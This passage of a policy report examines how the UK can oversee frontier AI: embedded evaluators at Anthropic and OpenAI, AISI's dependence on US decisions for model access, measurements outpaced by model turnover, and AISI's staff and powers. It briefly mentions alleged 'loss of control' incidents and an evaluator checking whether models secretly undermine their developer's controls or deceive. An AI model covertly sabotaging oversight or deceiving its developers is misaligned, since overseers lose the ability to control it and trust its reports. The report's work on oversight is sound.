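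There may have been many more incidents than the public knows about. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". The table shows what the companies had arranged by late November. It draws on ITPro, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and announcements by two evaluators, Apollo Research's *A Pilot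 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
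| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Test models and their safeguards | Early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly undermine their developer's controls | Six staff for four months; may explain publicly what limited its work |
| OpenAI | METR | Examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
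| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

METR has the strongest position because Anthropic can't veto its findings and can require only narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

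OpenAI's arrangements are weaker than its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four groups credible but notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. The announcement referred instead to the White House accord of September, which is less demanding.

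The companies also choose who examines them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

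Even good embedded evaluation would leave governments without much of the information they need. Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data, so METR can learn how Anthropic's staff use Claude but not how customers such as hospitals use it. METR is also a private organisation, and a government has no right to anything METR leaves out of its published reports.

California's SB 53 creates the clearest legal duty to report on internal use, requiring companies to send the state confidential risk summaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists this law and the EU code of practice among the requirements it is meant to satisfy. But a company can't report a danger it has overlooked, and British officials have no right to see the summaries.

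A stronger remedy would be a law giving a public body the right to see the records that METR sees, including how many agents a developer runs internally, what they are allowed to do and what has gone wrong. This would need many expert staff. Placing six in each of five developers would take 30, close to a third of AISI's technical staff if it has little more than the 100 it reports. Companies would object that a body holding several rivals' secrets would attract spies. A government could also misuse its access to put pressure on a developer it disliked, so the inspectors would need independence from ministers. A British law would also be hard to enforce in a laboratory in San Francisco.

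### Access that depends on another country

Events in September 2026 showed how much the UK's testing depends on decisions in Washington. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had access to some of the most capable models.

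Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The same report says that earlier in the year the US had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

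On 12 October, ministers announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them (The Indian Express). OpenAI says that AISI did test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Voluntary access is valuable but unreliable. The UK's AISI needs both the company and the US government to agree, and either is most likely to refuse when a model has dangerous capabilities, which is when the UK most needs to test it.

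Parliament could require companies to let AISI test a model before they sell it in the UK. British users might then get new models later, or not at all if a developer decided the market was too small. The US might treat the rule as a trade barrier, and President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The rule would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to organisations in the US. British companies could still suffer if someone stole such a model or if one of its agents attacked them.

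AISI's agreements with developers cover testing, not usage data, so the return of access in October provided no information about how people use the models. The UK can gather some of that evidence without Washington's cooperation by questioning British banks and hospitals.

British law is weakest when individuals use an American chatbot directly, because the company may keep all the records abroad. The UK could require companies to report basic figures, such as the number of British users and the purposes of their requests, as a condition of offering the service. This would be much less of a burden on a company than handing over an unreleased model, and would give the US government less reason to object on security grounds. But the UK government would still have to rely on the company's own figures unless an auditor could check them.

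### Models that change faster than the measurements

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capabilities. From February 2024 to June 2026, the leading model on this index changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that rate, about four models lead the index between one six-monthly survey and the next, and about 15 between rounds of the UK survey of financial firms, which takes place roughly every two years. Even the 17 days that AISI spent without new models equal about a third of a typical leader's time at the top.

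Organisations do not switch models every time a new one takes the lead. An electricity company may keep the same model for years, in which case a survey from last spring may still be accurate. The mismatch is much worse for cyber attacks, because attackers can switch to a better model on the day it comes out.

Tests have the same problem. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it on the first attempt, in just over five hours and without human help, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the model's work cost about $50 and that AISI had planned to use the test for several months. The network had no human defenders, and AISI tested the model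 without its usual safeguards, so the result does not mean any customer could do the same to a real company.

The National Cyber Security Centre responded by warning organisations that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. That warning appears to apply to the centre's own May 2025 assessment, which was meant to cover the period to 2027.

Measuring more often would help, but it would take more of firms' time. Suppose 200 firms each spend 20 hours on a questionnaire. Sending it every two years would take them an average of 2,000 hours a year in total, while sending it every seven weeks would take almost 30,000, and many firms would stop replying. A regulator could instead send a one-hour version every seven weeks, which would take about 1,500 hours a year, and save the long version for when something important changes. It could also ask which tasks depend on AI,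 since those answers go out of date more slowly than model names. Automatic reports from hosts would be faster still, but a permanent flow of data to the state would make the surveillance problem worse.

More frequent measurement cannot help when a harm develops slowly. Suppose researchers follow users of AI companions for two years to see whether they become lonelier. The leading model would change about 15 times in that period, and the company might withdraw the version the users started with. Developers could keep old versions available to researchers and record which version each participant used. The study would then show what an old model did, but the government would still have to judge whether the result applied to the new one. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that rapid technical change has prevented a stable scientific consensus across the field.

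### Staff, money and legal powers

AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard, with roughly eight times the budget of its US counterpart. But Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). Together that is at least $400 million a year, more than four times AISI's entire budget. If they invest this much, the largest source of expertise on AI risk may be evaluators that the developers have chosen.

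Civil service procedures, as well as pay, make it harder for the UK government to draw on technical experts. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion rules frustrate specialists. Security clearance is slow, and it can stop experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. Even fair practices such as hiding applicants' names can make rare technical talent harder to spot. AISI has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector, partly through a pilot scheme that speeds up hiring while keeping interviews and oversight.

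Extra staff would cost little compared with what developers spend. If each specialist cost £150,000 a year, 50 more would cost £7.5 million, or about 11% of AISI's budget. Keeping staff independent would be harder, because the people who best understand AI companies have often worked for them or may want to later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its evaluators, and a public body could adopt similar ones, though long cooling-off periods would deter some good candidates.

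Government bodies differ more in their legal powers than in their budgets. The European Commission can demand documents from developers and fine them, and UK financial regulators can question every firm they supervise, but AISI can only ask developers to cooperate. Giving AISI legal powers would make it less dependent on companies' goodwill, although companies might then volunteer less.

It also matters who holds the information. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency. People could reasonably worry if AISI received detailed records of what they ask chatbots, even if the law restricted how it used them. The Office for National Statistics would be a safer place for such data, but its confidentiality rules would stop it from telling a health regulator which hospitals used a faulty model. The regulator would have to ask each hospital,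 which would take longer, but each hospital would know what the state knows about it.
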